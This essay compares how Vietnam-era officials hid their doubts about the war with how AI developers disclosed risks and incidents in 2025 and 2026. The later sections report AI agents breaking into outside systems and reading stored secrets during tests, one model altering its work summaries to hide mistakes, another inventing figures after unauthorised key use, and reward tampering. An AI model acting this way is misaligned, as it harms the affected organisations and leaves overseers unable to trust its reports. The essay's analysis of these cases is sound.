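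Meeting minutes can mislead in the same way. Someone who read only the minutes of the June 1966 meeting on the fuel depots would think McNamara supported bombing them, although he had told Johnson of his fears by telephone. According to *McNamara in Crisis, 1966–1968*, McNaughton thought the meeting was "staged" and that Johnson had obviously already decided.

The recordings also sometimes show intent, which the Papers rarely do. When the Marines were about to land at Da Nang in 1965, Johnson suggested calling them a "security group" or something equally innocuous. McNamara objected that the administration would be "accused of falsifying the story". The Papers contain the later instruction to avoid any appearance of a sudden change in policy, but a generous reader could take that for ordinary caution. The conversation shows that McNamara knew how a misleading description would look, yet he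 went on helping Johnson play down the change.

The Papers also cannot explain the numbers campaign of 1967. The best evidence for that comes from CIA cables and from officers' testimony in Westmoreland's lawsuit against CBS. The Papers are a poor guide to Johnson's beliefs as well. He told McNamara in 1965 that he saw no way of winning, and three years later he dismissed the gloom around him as a puzzle. The recordings and his memoirs establish that he said both things, but not whether he had changed his mind in between or had always been able to believe whichever was useful at the time.

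## Why doubts stayed inside the government

Many officials wrote down their doubts about the war. Ford, in *Why CIA Analysts Were So Doubtful About Vietnam*, recalled that American officers in Saigon sometimes despaired of the South Vietnamese government but tended to confine their doubts to classified channels. The CIA's analysts did the same. In April 1965 an officer in the Office of National Estimates wrote that the chances were "considerably better than even" that the United States would have to disengage well short of its objectives. Officials had several reasons for not repeating such judgements in public, and those reasons sometimes differed between colonels and cabinet secretaries.

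### Careers that depended on reported progress

When officers report on a programme they run, a bad report counts against them. Military intelligence analysts had a similar problem, because they worked for the commanders whose progress they were measuring. George Allen, later Carver's deputy at the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that in the early 1960s military analysts had orders to produce "Headway Reports" containing only signs of progress. He was also warned, while at the Defense Intelligence Agency, that his briefings should not suggest any shortcomings in the military effort. Rovner interprets Allen's account to mean that analysts' prospects depended on going along.

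Civilians' careers could suffer too. According to Ford, the State Department sent Paul Kattenburg, a Southeast Asia expert and one of its doubters, to a "Siberia-type" assignment. Sometimes a department's budget was at stake. When the Pentagon took over CIA and aid programmes in Vietnam in 1962, field officers complained, but superiors weighing the budgetary advantages silenced them.

It is hard to tell how much of the optimism came from ambition, because an ambitious officer and one who sincerely believed in his work would have written much the same report. Allen was candid, yet he moved to the CIA and did well there. Concern for his career hardly explains McNamara's silence, because he had nothing to fear from losing his job. Basha i Novosejt shows that in the autumn of 1965 the Ford Foundation offered him its presidency and U.S. Steel sent his old mentor to recruit him.

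### Access to the President

An adviser has influence only while the President listens to him, so he has a reason to limit how much unwelcome news he delivers. McNaughton noted in his diary that he and McNamara were much less effective whenever Johnson was "really trusting the Chiefs". He also recorded a conversation with Ray Cline of the CIA about Stalin's last days, when nobody dared to confide in anyone. McNaughton remarked that Washington had "a minor degree of the same problem".

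McNamara learned over the bombing pause at the end of 1965 that pressing the President could backfire. He had told Johnson that the chances of military success were perhaps one in two or one in three, and he wanted to see whether a pause would lead to talks. Rusk and Clifford opposed it. McNamara interrupted his holiday to argue for it at Johnson's ranch, and Johnson gave way after Taylor came round and a Harris poll, whose question Johnson had written himself, showed public support. When the pause produced no talks, Johnson blamed McNamara. He called in the Wise Men, who favoured bombing the fuel depots that McNamara had wanted to spare. Basha i Novosejt argues that McNamara was by then learning to adjust his views to the President's biases.

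George Ball's experience suggests that fear of losing access explains officials' silence in public better than their silence in meetings with Johnson. Ball told Johnson in writing that the war was unwinnable and kept his position, and Johnson joked with him about the weakness of the government in Saigon. McCone, by contrast, lost influence with Johnson while arguing for heavier bombing. Johnson evidently tolerated some private dissent, at least from a man who defended the policy in public.

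### Loyalty and the Defense Secretary's job

McNamara thought he owed his loyalty to the President. When he took the job, he asked for a close working relationship with the President and for the President's full support as long as he was carrying out the President's policies. After leaving office, he told an interviewer that a higher loyalty to the nation that justified defying the President was "a heretical concept" that would destroy democracy. He said an official had to "subordinate a part of yourself, a part of your views".

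Loyalty of this kind allowed officials to tell the President their doubts. In January 1965 McNamara and McGeorge Bundy told Johnson that their obligations to him did not allow them to carry out his instructions "in silence" and let him think they saw real hope in those instructions. But loyalty required silence towards everyone else, and Johnson enforced it. He complained of "disloyalty in the highest ranks" and blamed McNamara for leaks. He even pursued people who had left the government. In September 1965 Roger Hilsman, a former State Department official then teaching at Columbia University, publicly called the decision to bomb North Vietnam "tragic". On Johnson's instructions, Bundy "read the riot act" to Hilsman and arranged for people Hilsman respected to do the same, beginning with Averell Harriman.

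McNamara also took a narrow view of what a Defense Secretary should advise on. Congress had reorganised the Pentagon in 1958 to put the armed services firmly under civilian control. In McNamara's view, the White House and the State Department chose the strategy, and his department worked out the forces and money needed to carry it out. In a later oral history he said that his part was only to "comment on the military implications". Basha i Novosejt thinks this view shaped all of McNamara's recommendations in 1965. That March he complained to Johnson that "we're drifting from day to day" and that the government needed a clearer plan, but he did not supply one.

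McNamara had a serious reason for keeping the Pentagon from judging strategy. If it did, each service could argue for whatever strategy gave it the most money, which would have undone his own reforms. In the *Conclusion* to her book, Basha i Novosejt considers the alternatives. Giving the generals a larger voice looked unpromising, since their proposals often ignored the economic cost and the wider Cold War. Letting the Defense Department run the diplomacy would have created other problems.

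But McNamara did not keep to his own rule. He pressed for the bombing pause as a route to negotiations, and in May 1967 he proposed that the United States redefine its war aims, which was a matter of strategy. The narrow account of his office comes partly from his later recollections, and it shifts much of the responsibility for the war to Rusk and the White House. Nor was his loyalty purely to the presidency. According to the *Conclusion*, when he broke with Johnson he replaced it with a renewed loyalty to the Kennedys. His idea of the job probably restrained him, most of all in 1965, but he could set it aside when he cared enough.

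### Domestic reform and the fear of blame

Johnson had his own reason to avoid a public debate about the war in 1965. Congress was considering Medicare, which would provide health insurance for the elderly, and the Voting Rights Act, which would protect black voters. He feared that a "war psychosis" would endanger both bills. An open request for war money would have let opponents of his programme argue that the country could not afford it.

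That July McNamara and his advisers wanted to tell the public that American troops were already in combat, call up the reserves and ask Congress for a large supplementary budget. McNamara had sounded out Senator Stennis in preparation. While McNamara was in Saigon, his deputy, Cyrus Vance, told him that Johnson would not ask for the money. Johnson accepted the reserve call-up at first but dropped it within a few days. He suggested that McNamara shift funds within the defence budget and go to Congress in January, when the domestic bills would be safe.

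Both bills became law within ten days of Johnson's press conference on 28 July, so protecting them cannot explain what followed. Johnson had other legislation to protect, but until 1968 the Pentagon kept budgeting as though the war would end by the following June. Even in July the domestic programme was not the only motive, since Bundy and Rusk also wanted to play down the change because they feared it would "elicit drama" abroad as well as at home.

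Johnson also feared being blamed for defeat. Republicans had attacked the Democrats for having "lost" China to the communists in 1949, and Ford thinks the charge was still potent. Kennedy and Johnson both said repeatedly that they would not be the president who lost Vietnam. A president who fears that blame has a motive to fight and to hide how badly the war is going, since admitting that he may lose is likely to bring the blame on. In the spring of 1965 Johnson told his advisers that he was "tired of taking the blame", and they almost certainly understood that he wanted to avoid more of it.

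The danger may have been smaller than it looked to Johnson. He had just won the 1964 election by a landslide, and some of the most senior Democrats in the Senate were urging him to negotiate. Still, his fear matters more than the actual danger for explaining his conduct. It more directly explains his refusal to withdraw than any particular misleading statement.

### What Saigon and Hanoi might hear

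Officials also worried about how Saigon and Hanoi would react to open doubts. They thought the South Vietnamese would stop fighting if they learned that the Americans expected to lose, which probably explains why McNamara declared himself optimistic in Saigon in December 1963. They also thought Hanoi would hold out longer if it saw signs of weakness. In January 1966, when Johnson was about to resume the bombing, McNamara gave McNaughton five reasons for doing so. The first was to send "the right signal to the North", the second was to send the right signal to the South, and the third was to damage the supply routes. Clifford had opposed the pause in the bombing partly because he thought it would look weak.

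This argument was reasonable, and bad news can destroy an ally's morale. But the government's own analysts gave little reason to think that public statements could persuade Hanoi to give up the war. In November 1964 an intelligence panel judged it quite likely that North Vietnam would accept damage in a "test of wills" and would expect American determination to weaken over time. If the panel was right, optimistic forecasts were a poor signal, because events would soon contradict them. McNamara's advice in October 1966 to prepare openly for a longer war reflected a similar view.

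A president could not publicly encourage Saigon without Americans hearing him. Voters and members of Congress took his statements as information about the war, and nobody told them which ones were meant mainly for foreign audiences.

### Secrecy

Secrecy prevented the doubters from correcting the public account. An analyst who read in the newspaper that South Vietnam's army was improving could not publicly cite his own estimate. Secrecy also let officials choose which experts the President heard from. In July 1965 Johnson consulted the Wise Men, including former Secretary of State Dean Acheson, and they urged him to act decisively. Basha i Novosejt points out that they had not seen all the intelligence on Vietnam. Their reputations made the decision look better supported than it was.

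Secrecy and rank together could hide dissent almost completely, even from others in the government. General William DePuy said in 1988 that he could not remember anybody questioning whether the Saigon government was too weak to be worth defending, "not even the experts", although CIA analysts had been raising that question for years. Some doubts were not written down because nobody asked for them. According to Ford, the estimators' doubts about the domino theory "went unvoiced for years", under four administrations, until the White House asked for their opinion in mid-1964. Some of the fiercest dissent in the government was in McNaughton's office, International Security Affairs, but it rarely left the office.

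Sceptics did compare notes, however, and analysts at the CIA, the State Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency often reached similar conclusions. Ford says the CIA's analysts had no sources that other offices lacked. Much of what they knew was also in print. Late in 1965 Hilsman sent McNaughton's deputy, Adam Yarmolinsky, an article by the Indochina scholar Bernard Fall, who thought the United States was tying its credibility to a "fundamentally weak" government. Yarmolinsky replied somewhat condescendingly about Hilsman's "academic uneasiness", but he forwarded the article to McNamara as worth reading in full. Two months later McNamara was discussing it with McNaughton.

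Anyone could read Fall's work, but the public could not learn that the Secretary of Defense thought it worth reading. The most important secret was often what senior officials thought about the war, rather than a fact about Vietnam.

Dissent inside the government sometimes had an effect. According to the *Conclusion*, McNaughton's office produced the policy of Vietnamization, which meant handing the fighting back to the South Vietnamese and later provided the basis for American withdrawal. Paul Warnke, a leading designer of the policy, stayed to serve McNamara's two successors. This is an argument for staying and keeping quiet, though the policy came after several years of escalation.

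### Rovner's model

These incentives explain why an official might hold back, but not why leaders sometimes press the intelligence agencies to change their conclusions. Presidents do not have to read an estimate, let alone follow it, so pressing analysts to rewrite one seems a needless risk. Rovner set out to explain why leaders take it.

He starts from the idea that some friction between policymakers and analysts is normal, because policymakers want clear answers and trust their own judgement, while analysts deal in probabilities. He identifies three ways the relationship can break down.

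**Neglect** occurs when policymakers ignore intelligence or use only the parts that support their views. Johnson's memoirs are a good sign of this neglect. Chester Cooper, who served on Johnson's National Security Council staff, observed that they quote many documents on Vietnam but never refer to a National Intelligence Estimate.

In **excessive harmony**, the two sides agree so comfortably that neither challenges the other. Rovner's main example is Israel in 1973, when ministers and intelligence officers shared a theory that Egypt would not attack until it had long-range bombers and missiles. They held to it while evidence of an attack accumulated, and Israel took no preliminary steps towards mobilising until the day before the war.

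**Politicisation** means manipulating an estimate to fit the policy. Leaders can do this directly, by demanding particular conclusions or appointing compliant people, or indirectly, by hinting at what they want to read. It took pressure to produce the Vietnam estimate of April 1963, but anyone who saw only the final text would have taken it for harmony.

Rovner calls his explanation the oversell model. He argues that politicisation becomes likely when two conditions hold, neither of which is enough alone. First, leaders must have publicly committed themselves to a policy, so that reversing it would hurt them politically. Second, there must be a "critical constituency", which he defines as any domestic group that can damage the policy or the leader's career, such as the public, the legislature, the leader's own party or a single-issue movement.

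Leaders who face a political threat from a sceptical group want to show that all the experts agree with them. Intelligence agencies are especially useful for this because they have secret information and a reputation for independence, so sceptics are inclined to defer to them. For the same reason, their dissent is unusually harmful if it becomes public, and a leader who could otherwise have ignored a gloomy estimate needs it changed. The pressure on the agencies is likely to be more direct when the political threat is greater.

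Johnson's administration responded differently to two unwelcome CIA judgments. In March 1964, National Security Action Memorandum 288 predicted that almost all of Southeast Asia would probably fall under communist dominance if South Vietnam were lost. The CIA's estimators disagreed in June, but officials kept using the domino theory and did not ask them to reconsider. In 1967, when the CIA wanted to raise its count of enemy forces, the administration pressed it to accept the military's lower figure. Rovner attributes the difference to changes at home.

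| | 1964 | 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| What the CIA questioned | The domino theory, and so the reason for intervening | The size of the enemy, and so the strategy of attrition |
| Public commitment | Johnson avoided a firm commitment on Vietnam policy | Johnson had committed himself to a costly war and its strategy |
| Organised opposition | None that threatened the policy | Critics in the public and Congress, and a growing anti-war movement |
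| Director of the CIA | McCone, distant from Johnson | Helms, respected and regularly present at high-level meetings |
| Response | Neglect | Politicisation |

A Gallup poll from early 1964 found that only 37 per cent of Americans were paying more than fleeting attention to Vietnam, so Johnson had little reason to fear a classified paper that disagreed with him. By the end of 1965, few Americans were unaware of the war.

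The row for the CIA's director suggests a rival explanation, that agencies may become vulnerable to pressure when their chiefs grow close to the President, as Helms did, and start to value that access. Rovner accepts that this also fits the general outcome but argues that his own model better explains the form and timing of the pressure. Carver's career is some evidence for the rival view, since he had remarkable access to senior officials and, by Ford's account, fairly regularly gave them more optimistic judgements than the CIA's analysts held.

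Rovner uses later cases to test the competing explanations. Nixon distrusted the CIA and was hostile to Helms, so theories based on closeness predict that he would ignore the agency. Instead, his administration pressed it in 1969 for a more alarming estimate of a new Soviet missile. Two other theories hold that agencies give way when they depend on the White House for money and protection, or when their work is organisationally mixed with policymaking. Both predict much stronger pressure in 1976 than in 1969, because a reorganisation had brought the estimators closer to the White House and congressional investigations had left the agencies needing protection. Rovner concludes that domestic politics explains the cases better than organisation does.

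Rovner also considers the psychological argument that Johnson, under the strain of the war, needed to feel that his whole government was behind him. He doubts that explanations based on one person's character can tell us much about other cases, and finds them less satisfying than domestic politics. Johnson was the same man in both years, so his temperament alone can't explain why he ignored the CIA in one and pressed it in the other. But a need for reassurance could have grown with the casualties, and the psychological and political explanations are compatible.

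The Vietnam comparison cannot support the model by itself, and Rovner treats it as an easy first test. Public commitment and organised opposition were both low in 1964 and both high in 1967, so comparing the two years cannot show that both are necessary. The evidence on who applied the pressure in 1967 is also less clear than his summary, in which the White House forced the CIA to give way. The bluntest demands on record came from MACV and from Komer, who had gone to Saigon from Johnson's staff, and Carver said he had proposed the compromise himself.

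Rovner's model explains the rewriting of the 1963 estimate less well. Few Americans were following Vietnam then, and no organised group threatened Kennedy's policy, yet officials put heavy pressure on the estimators. Part of the reason may be that the first pressure came from McCone, the CIA's director. Rovner recognises that intelligence chiefs can distort estimates too, but he built his model to explain the behaviour of political leaders. The model therefore covers only some of the ways a pessimistic judgement can disappear.

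### When a war leader may keep doubts private

Keeping doubts private is not always improper. If a President announces that an ally will probably collapse, the ally's soldiers may desert and its officials may make a deal with the other side, so the forecast can help cause the collapse. Advisers who expect newspapers to publish their memoranda will write them for the public, and the President will get worse advice. McNamara's worry about democracy also has some force. Voters elected Johnson, and a cabinet officer who publicly campaigned against his policy while keeping the job would be using authority that belonged to the President.

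The defence works best for silence and for statements of resolve. McNamara could decline to give odds, or say that the United States was determined to succeed, without misleading anyone about the facts. The defence does not cover saying he was optimistic when he wasn't. It also works only if there is something to hide from the enemy. In April 1965 Johnson ordered officials to play down the Marines' new mission, but the Viet Cong would learn of it when the Marines attacked them, so the order was most likely to mislead Americans.

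The case for keeping doubts private is weakest when legislators are voting on the strength of the public account. Under the Constitution, Congress declares war and controls spending. A senator who votes for a limited, temporary effort has not agreed to a long war with uncertain prospects, and he can hardly take the vote back once troops are in battle. McNamara had sworn to protect the Constitution, which Basha i Novosejt interprets as including a duty to tell Congress the truth. McNamara's argument about democracy therefore counts against him, because the members of Congress were elected too. According to the *Conclusion*, the Pentagon did not give Congress the full anticipated cost of the war until 1968.

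Rovner's model suggests why officials are especially likely to mislead at such moments. A legislature that can cut off funding is a critical constituency, which gives leaders the strongest reason to claim more agreement and confidence than they have.

Congress was partly to blame, since the Senate Armed Services Committee knew that McNamara's budgets rested on problematic assumptions. But only a few senators privately understood this, and the others had to vote without that knowledge.

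Officials could also have told Congress more without telling Hanoi, by briefing members in closed session. Rusk and McNamara did something like this with a few members in December 1965. That spring, McNamara had recommended telling congressional leaders about the Marines' new mission, but Johnson did not want a public debate and overruled him.

McNamara then had to choose between resigning, telling Congress anyway and staying silent. Basha i Novosejt thinks he most probably stayed because he believed nobody else could better resist further escalation, which might bring China into the war, and above all because he was loyal to the presidency. He did restrain the generals, and in 1967 he helped to hold the troop total well below what they wanted. That is the best justification for his staying in office, but a weaker one for misleading Congress, because he may have been able to speak candidly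 and keep his job. In August 1967 he told Stennis's committee plainly that bombing would not win the war, and he remained Secretary of Defense for another six months.

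## 2025–2026: what AI developers disclosed about risk, and when

Historians can compare McNamara's speeches with his memoranda because the memoranda eventually became public. People who study AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly rely on what the companies publish, together with press reports and a few government records. These sources show fairly well when a company admitted that something had gone wrong, but they are much less useful for learning what its leaders privately expected to happen next.

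Most of the incidents that became public in 2026 involved AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. That year, several agents got into other organisations' systems while developers were training or testing them before release. The best-documented cases come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express.

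### Four dates for each incident

The table follows five incidents from the event to the public announcement. A dash means that OpenAI's public summary names no outside victim.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a model under test uploaded a file to the internet in order to cite it | October 2025 | Apparently after mid-March 2026 | — | 16 September 2026 |
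| Anthropic: Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during tests | From April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July, though it could not reach one of the three | 30 July |
| OpenAI: an agent got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September |
| OpenAI: a model built for long tasks failed in new ways during internal use | Before 20 July 2026 | Before 20 July, when it paused access | — | 20 July |
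| OpenAI: agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | From 11 July 2026 | 20 July | 20–21 July | The attack on 16 July, OpenAI's part in it on 21 July |

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company would report misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) and gives six examples, including the October 2025 case. OpenAI said it had observed all six in the previous six months, but The Indian Express dated this one to the previous October. Both dates can be right only if OpenAI noticed the behaviour at least four months after it occurred. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", and that it had often waited to report several cases together.

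### The Medicare portal

The Medicare case is the best documented. On 23 November 2026 Katy Gallagher, an Australian minister, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline drawn from them. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into a portal that Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme, uses to publish statistics. OpenAI's security staff had written up the incident by 12 August, during a review of old training and test runs that the company began after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September.

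The 84-day delay reported in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* involved two failures. For about eight weeks OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done, so its monitoring had failed. After finding out, it waited at least four more weeks to tell the Australian government. OpenAI said it had wanted to give a full account and needed time to investigate, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, as Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the response had not been good enough, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* (2026).

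The delayed disclosure was also incomplete. In its email, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed "patient-level records, personal information or credentials". Eighteen days later, it apologised publicly in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to the extracts in Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's investigators found more in the meantime, in which case OpenAI believed the email's false claim when it sent it. A briefing for Gallagher on 18 September repeated the mistaken claim that there was no evidence of access to credentials.

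The Australian government was responsible for some of the remaining delay. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They read the email on 11 September and confirmed the weakness on the 15th. The Prime Minister's office heard about it on the 19th. By then the agency's head of information security had written that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything "without mutual agreement".

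OpenAI's review identified activity at four Australian public bodies. OpenAI judged that the case at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet its threshold for disclosure, because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". Yet OpenAI also reported failed attempts to bypass access controls. Those attempts matter for predicting what agents will do, even if someone worried about stolen data can reasonably ignore them.

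### What OpenAI knew about Hugging Face

The dates that the software developer Simon Willison collected in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* suggest that OpenAI failed until 20 July to connect its own investigation with the attack on Hugging Face. Readers of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, could easily conclude instead that OpenAI held the news back for ten days. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI asked Hugging Face that day whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to help cancel some credentials it had found in its own investigation, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and realised that both companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced this the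 next day, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

On this evidence, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack within about a day of discovering it. The attack had begun nine days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) raises the possibility that OpenAI had reason to expect trouble. If so, it may have misread the signs, as Carver misread Layton's paper before Tet, or understood them and kept quiet. The outside review could not settle this. OpenAI had asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

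### Anthropic's changing explanation

On 23 July, after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its past test runs for cases in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. It identified three break-ins the next day and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. O'Neill and Ghaffary noted in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that neither the company nor its victims had noticed anything since April. Anthropic's monitoring had therefore been no better than OpenAI's. But Anthropic disclosed the break-ins six days after finding them, while the public learned of the Medicare case at least six weeks after OpenAI found it.

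Anthropic's explanation changed within a month. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model during a test, and alignment means getting a model to act as its developers intend. An internet connection that should have been closed was open, and Anthropic had told the models there was no connection. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic still blamed its security but added "two alignment issues". These were motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

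A careful reader could have questioned the July explanation using facts in the same post. Anthropic reported that in all four runs behind the most serious break-in, the model eventually identified the target as real in its written reasoning, and that none of the runs stopped for that reason. Anthropic had also described both tendencies in earlier system cards, the reports that developers publish with a model about its tests and risks.

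By August Anthropic had another reason to reconsider. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so a connection left open by mistake could not explain the actions. Anthropic may simply have changed its mind as the evidence came in. Its July explanation was the more comfortable one, but it had published the facts that counted against it.

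### Late news and hidden forecasts

The dates above all concern events that had already happened, whereas a gap between private and public judgment concerns what the people in charge think is likely. A company can report a break-in three months late even if its executives are as hopeful in private as in public, and it can report every incident promptly while hiding what it expects. None of these cases shows that an AI developer's leaders privately expected worse than they told the public, though a few pieces of evidence come close enough to need examining.

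Anthropic wrote on 31 August that in early April it had determined that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses". It said it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. For about a month it also froze changes to its training environments, the artificial tasks on which models learn by trial and error, because faults were appearing faster than staff could deal with them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using. In February it had discarded three days of training on a new model, Mythos Preview, after seeing signs that the model was learning to earn rewards without doing the work.

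Anthropic publicly described these gloomy private judgements months later. A full parallel with the Vietnam-era officials would also need a public assurance from April that its defences were keeping up. O'Neill and Ghaffary record something closer to a warning from about that time, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was so powerful and potentially dangerous that it would strictly limit its release. But that announcement was about the model's abilities, and people could have read it without learning anything about the state of Anthropic's own security.

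The six examples OpenAI gave on 16 September are a better candidate for a misleading statement. The Medicare case did not appear to be among them, as Tom's Hardware noted, although OpenAI had known about it for at least five weeks. Readers might have assumed that the six were the worst recent cases. In the terms used for Vietnam, the list was true but selective.

OpenAI had a defensible reason for the omission. Services Australia did not take the portal offline until the evening of 15 September, and earlier publicity might have drawn attackers to it. According to Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, the new rules also put complicated third-party cases on a slower track, which would have covered the Hugging Face attack too. Neither reason explains why OpenAI did not tell the agency in August.

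A former Anthropic employee wrote in September that many people in the AI industry "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and several people still working at AI companies agreed, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models*. This is evidence of private pessimism, but it is hard to use because "could" can mean anything from a remote chance to a strong one. The people who held this belief were also not necessarily the ones who approved their companies' public statements.

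People in the industry have also voiced this fear publicly. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support a way to deliberately pace AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it too, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s models gained unauthorised ‘real-world’ access during testing*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, did not sign, but he said on a podcast that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

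On 16 September OpenAI wrote that the industry had not solved alignment well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Kai Chen, its head of alignment research, gave Wired nearly the same sentence, but as The Indian Express quotes it, he left out "for much longer", so his warning applies immediately. A difference like this would be worth pursuing as possible evidence of a gap between what OpenAI's managers thought and what it published, but both versions were public on the same day.

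The Australian documents mostly record how the government responded and what OpenAI told it, so they reveal little about any forecasts OpenAI's staff shared only among themselves. They do contain one small contrast between the government's private and public judgements, but the private one was milder, the reverse of the Vietnam cases. Officials privately rated the incident's impact "low", and a few days later Albanese publicly called it "obviously unacceptable". Both judgements can be right, since a break-in can do little damage and still be unacceptable.

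### Bad news the developers published

The developers also published much that a company trying only to look safe would have withheld. According to Axios, OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack disclosed that the company's agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its existing tests had missed the failures that made it pause access to the long-task model. It restored limited access after adding new tests and closer monitoring.

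The six examples from September were also unflattering. During training, one model altered summaries of its work to cover up mistakes. Another used an access key without permission, still failed to find the earnings figures a user wanted, and made them up. OpenAI warned readers not to infer from these individual cases how often such things happen. The warning is fair, but outsiders are left with examples and no rate. Anthropic's July post was more useful in this respect because it gave the number of runs the company had searched.

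Anthropic also published an experiment in which its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model attacked outside systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice about biological weapons to satisfy a grader. None of the company's released models behaved as badly in the same tests. The experiment reflects badly on Anthropic's training, but it helps the company by suggesting that removing bad environments works. The company also admitted that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments, which then stayed in use too long.

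In August OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capability, the most serious level in its safety framework, in a model it had not yet released. An official who was hopeful in public but pessimistic in private would be unlikely to volunteer this. But the phrase is a hedge that gives no probability and protects the company whether or not the danger turns out to be real.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because it meant giving up a product. The company announced on 28 September that it would not release the model. Smalley and Greig attributed the decision to the model's tendency to deceive users, while NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reported more generally that the model had failed its safety evaluations. The announcement came shortly before the apology to Australia, when OpenAI badly needed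 to look responsible. That may have affected how it presented the decision, but a company that only wanted to hide bad results could have delayed the model without giving a reason.

These disclosures are evidence against the idea that AI developers routinely express optimism in public while being alarmed in private, but they cannot show how much the companies left out. The Johnson administration also published some bad news, including U.S. casualties, while keeping McNamara's forecasts secret.

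### Amodei's warning and the "low" rating

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down and set out a three-step plan, which Varghese described as a way to allow more time to manage the risks. Ten days later his company, Anthropic, seemed more reassuring, rating the risk from misalignment "low" in the system card for a new model, Claude Opus 5.5.

Both statements can be true. The card's rating applies to one model, while Amodei was talking about how fast the whole industry builds new ones, so his warning also covers other companies' models and models that do not exist yet. Someone can think that today's model is fairly safe and that the next few may not be, especially if each arrives before anyone understands the previous one.

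A low risk can also add up when people take it repeatedly. Anthropic's search found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500, and these compromised three organisations. The rating on the card may refer to a different and more serious kind of harm, but that risk adds up in the same way each time a developer releases another capable model.

A harder question is why Anthropic published another model ten days later if Amodei thought the industry was moving too fast. Anthropic had given a partial answer on 31 August, when it distinguished a company putting its own safety ahead of speed from a whole field agreeing to slow down, which it said requires coordination between governments and industry. That position is coherent, and a company that stopped alone might achieve little. But any company that wanted to keep racing would say the same thing, so the argument does not show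 which motive Anthropic had.

This also differs from October and November 1966, when McNamara told Johnson in secret why many more troops would not help and gave reporters the encouraging part. Amodei published the alarming half, and anyone could compare it with the system card. Showing a gap between Anthropic's internal and public views would take different evidence, such as a note from September in which the people who chose the word "low" said they thought the risk was higher.

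The rating could still be wrong even if no one hid anything. Anthropic had missed its models' break-ins for more than three months, and it acknowledged on 31 August that its monitoring had neglected evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It has since added safeguards, but having recently found one such gap, it can't be very sure that there are no others. The intelligence agencies' April 1963 estimate also rested on reports that left out the worst news, and some of the officials who approved it believed it.

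## How an internal–public gap could arise at an AI developer

Most of the reasons officials had for hiding their doubts about Vietnam have some counterpart in the AI industry, and these could lead an AI developer's leaders to sound more optimistic in public than they are in private. The strength of the evidence varies a great deal. In the table, "documented" means a company, one of its employees or an official report has described the incentive or practice. "Plausible" means the motive clearly exists but nobody has shown that it changed what a company said about risk. "Speculative" means the connection is a guess.

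| Reason for silence in Vietnam | Possible counterpart at an AI developer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Voters might punish the President | Investors might refuse to buy shares | Plausible |
| Hanoi might take heart | Rivals might pull ahead | Documented as a reason to keep building, speculative as a reason to hide doubts |
| The President had publicly committed himself | The company has announced a launch date | Speculative |
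| The President had publicly committed himself | The company has published a safety pledge | Documented |
| Advisers wanted to keep their office and access | Employees own shares, and outside testers need access to models | Plausible |
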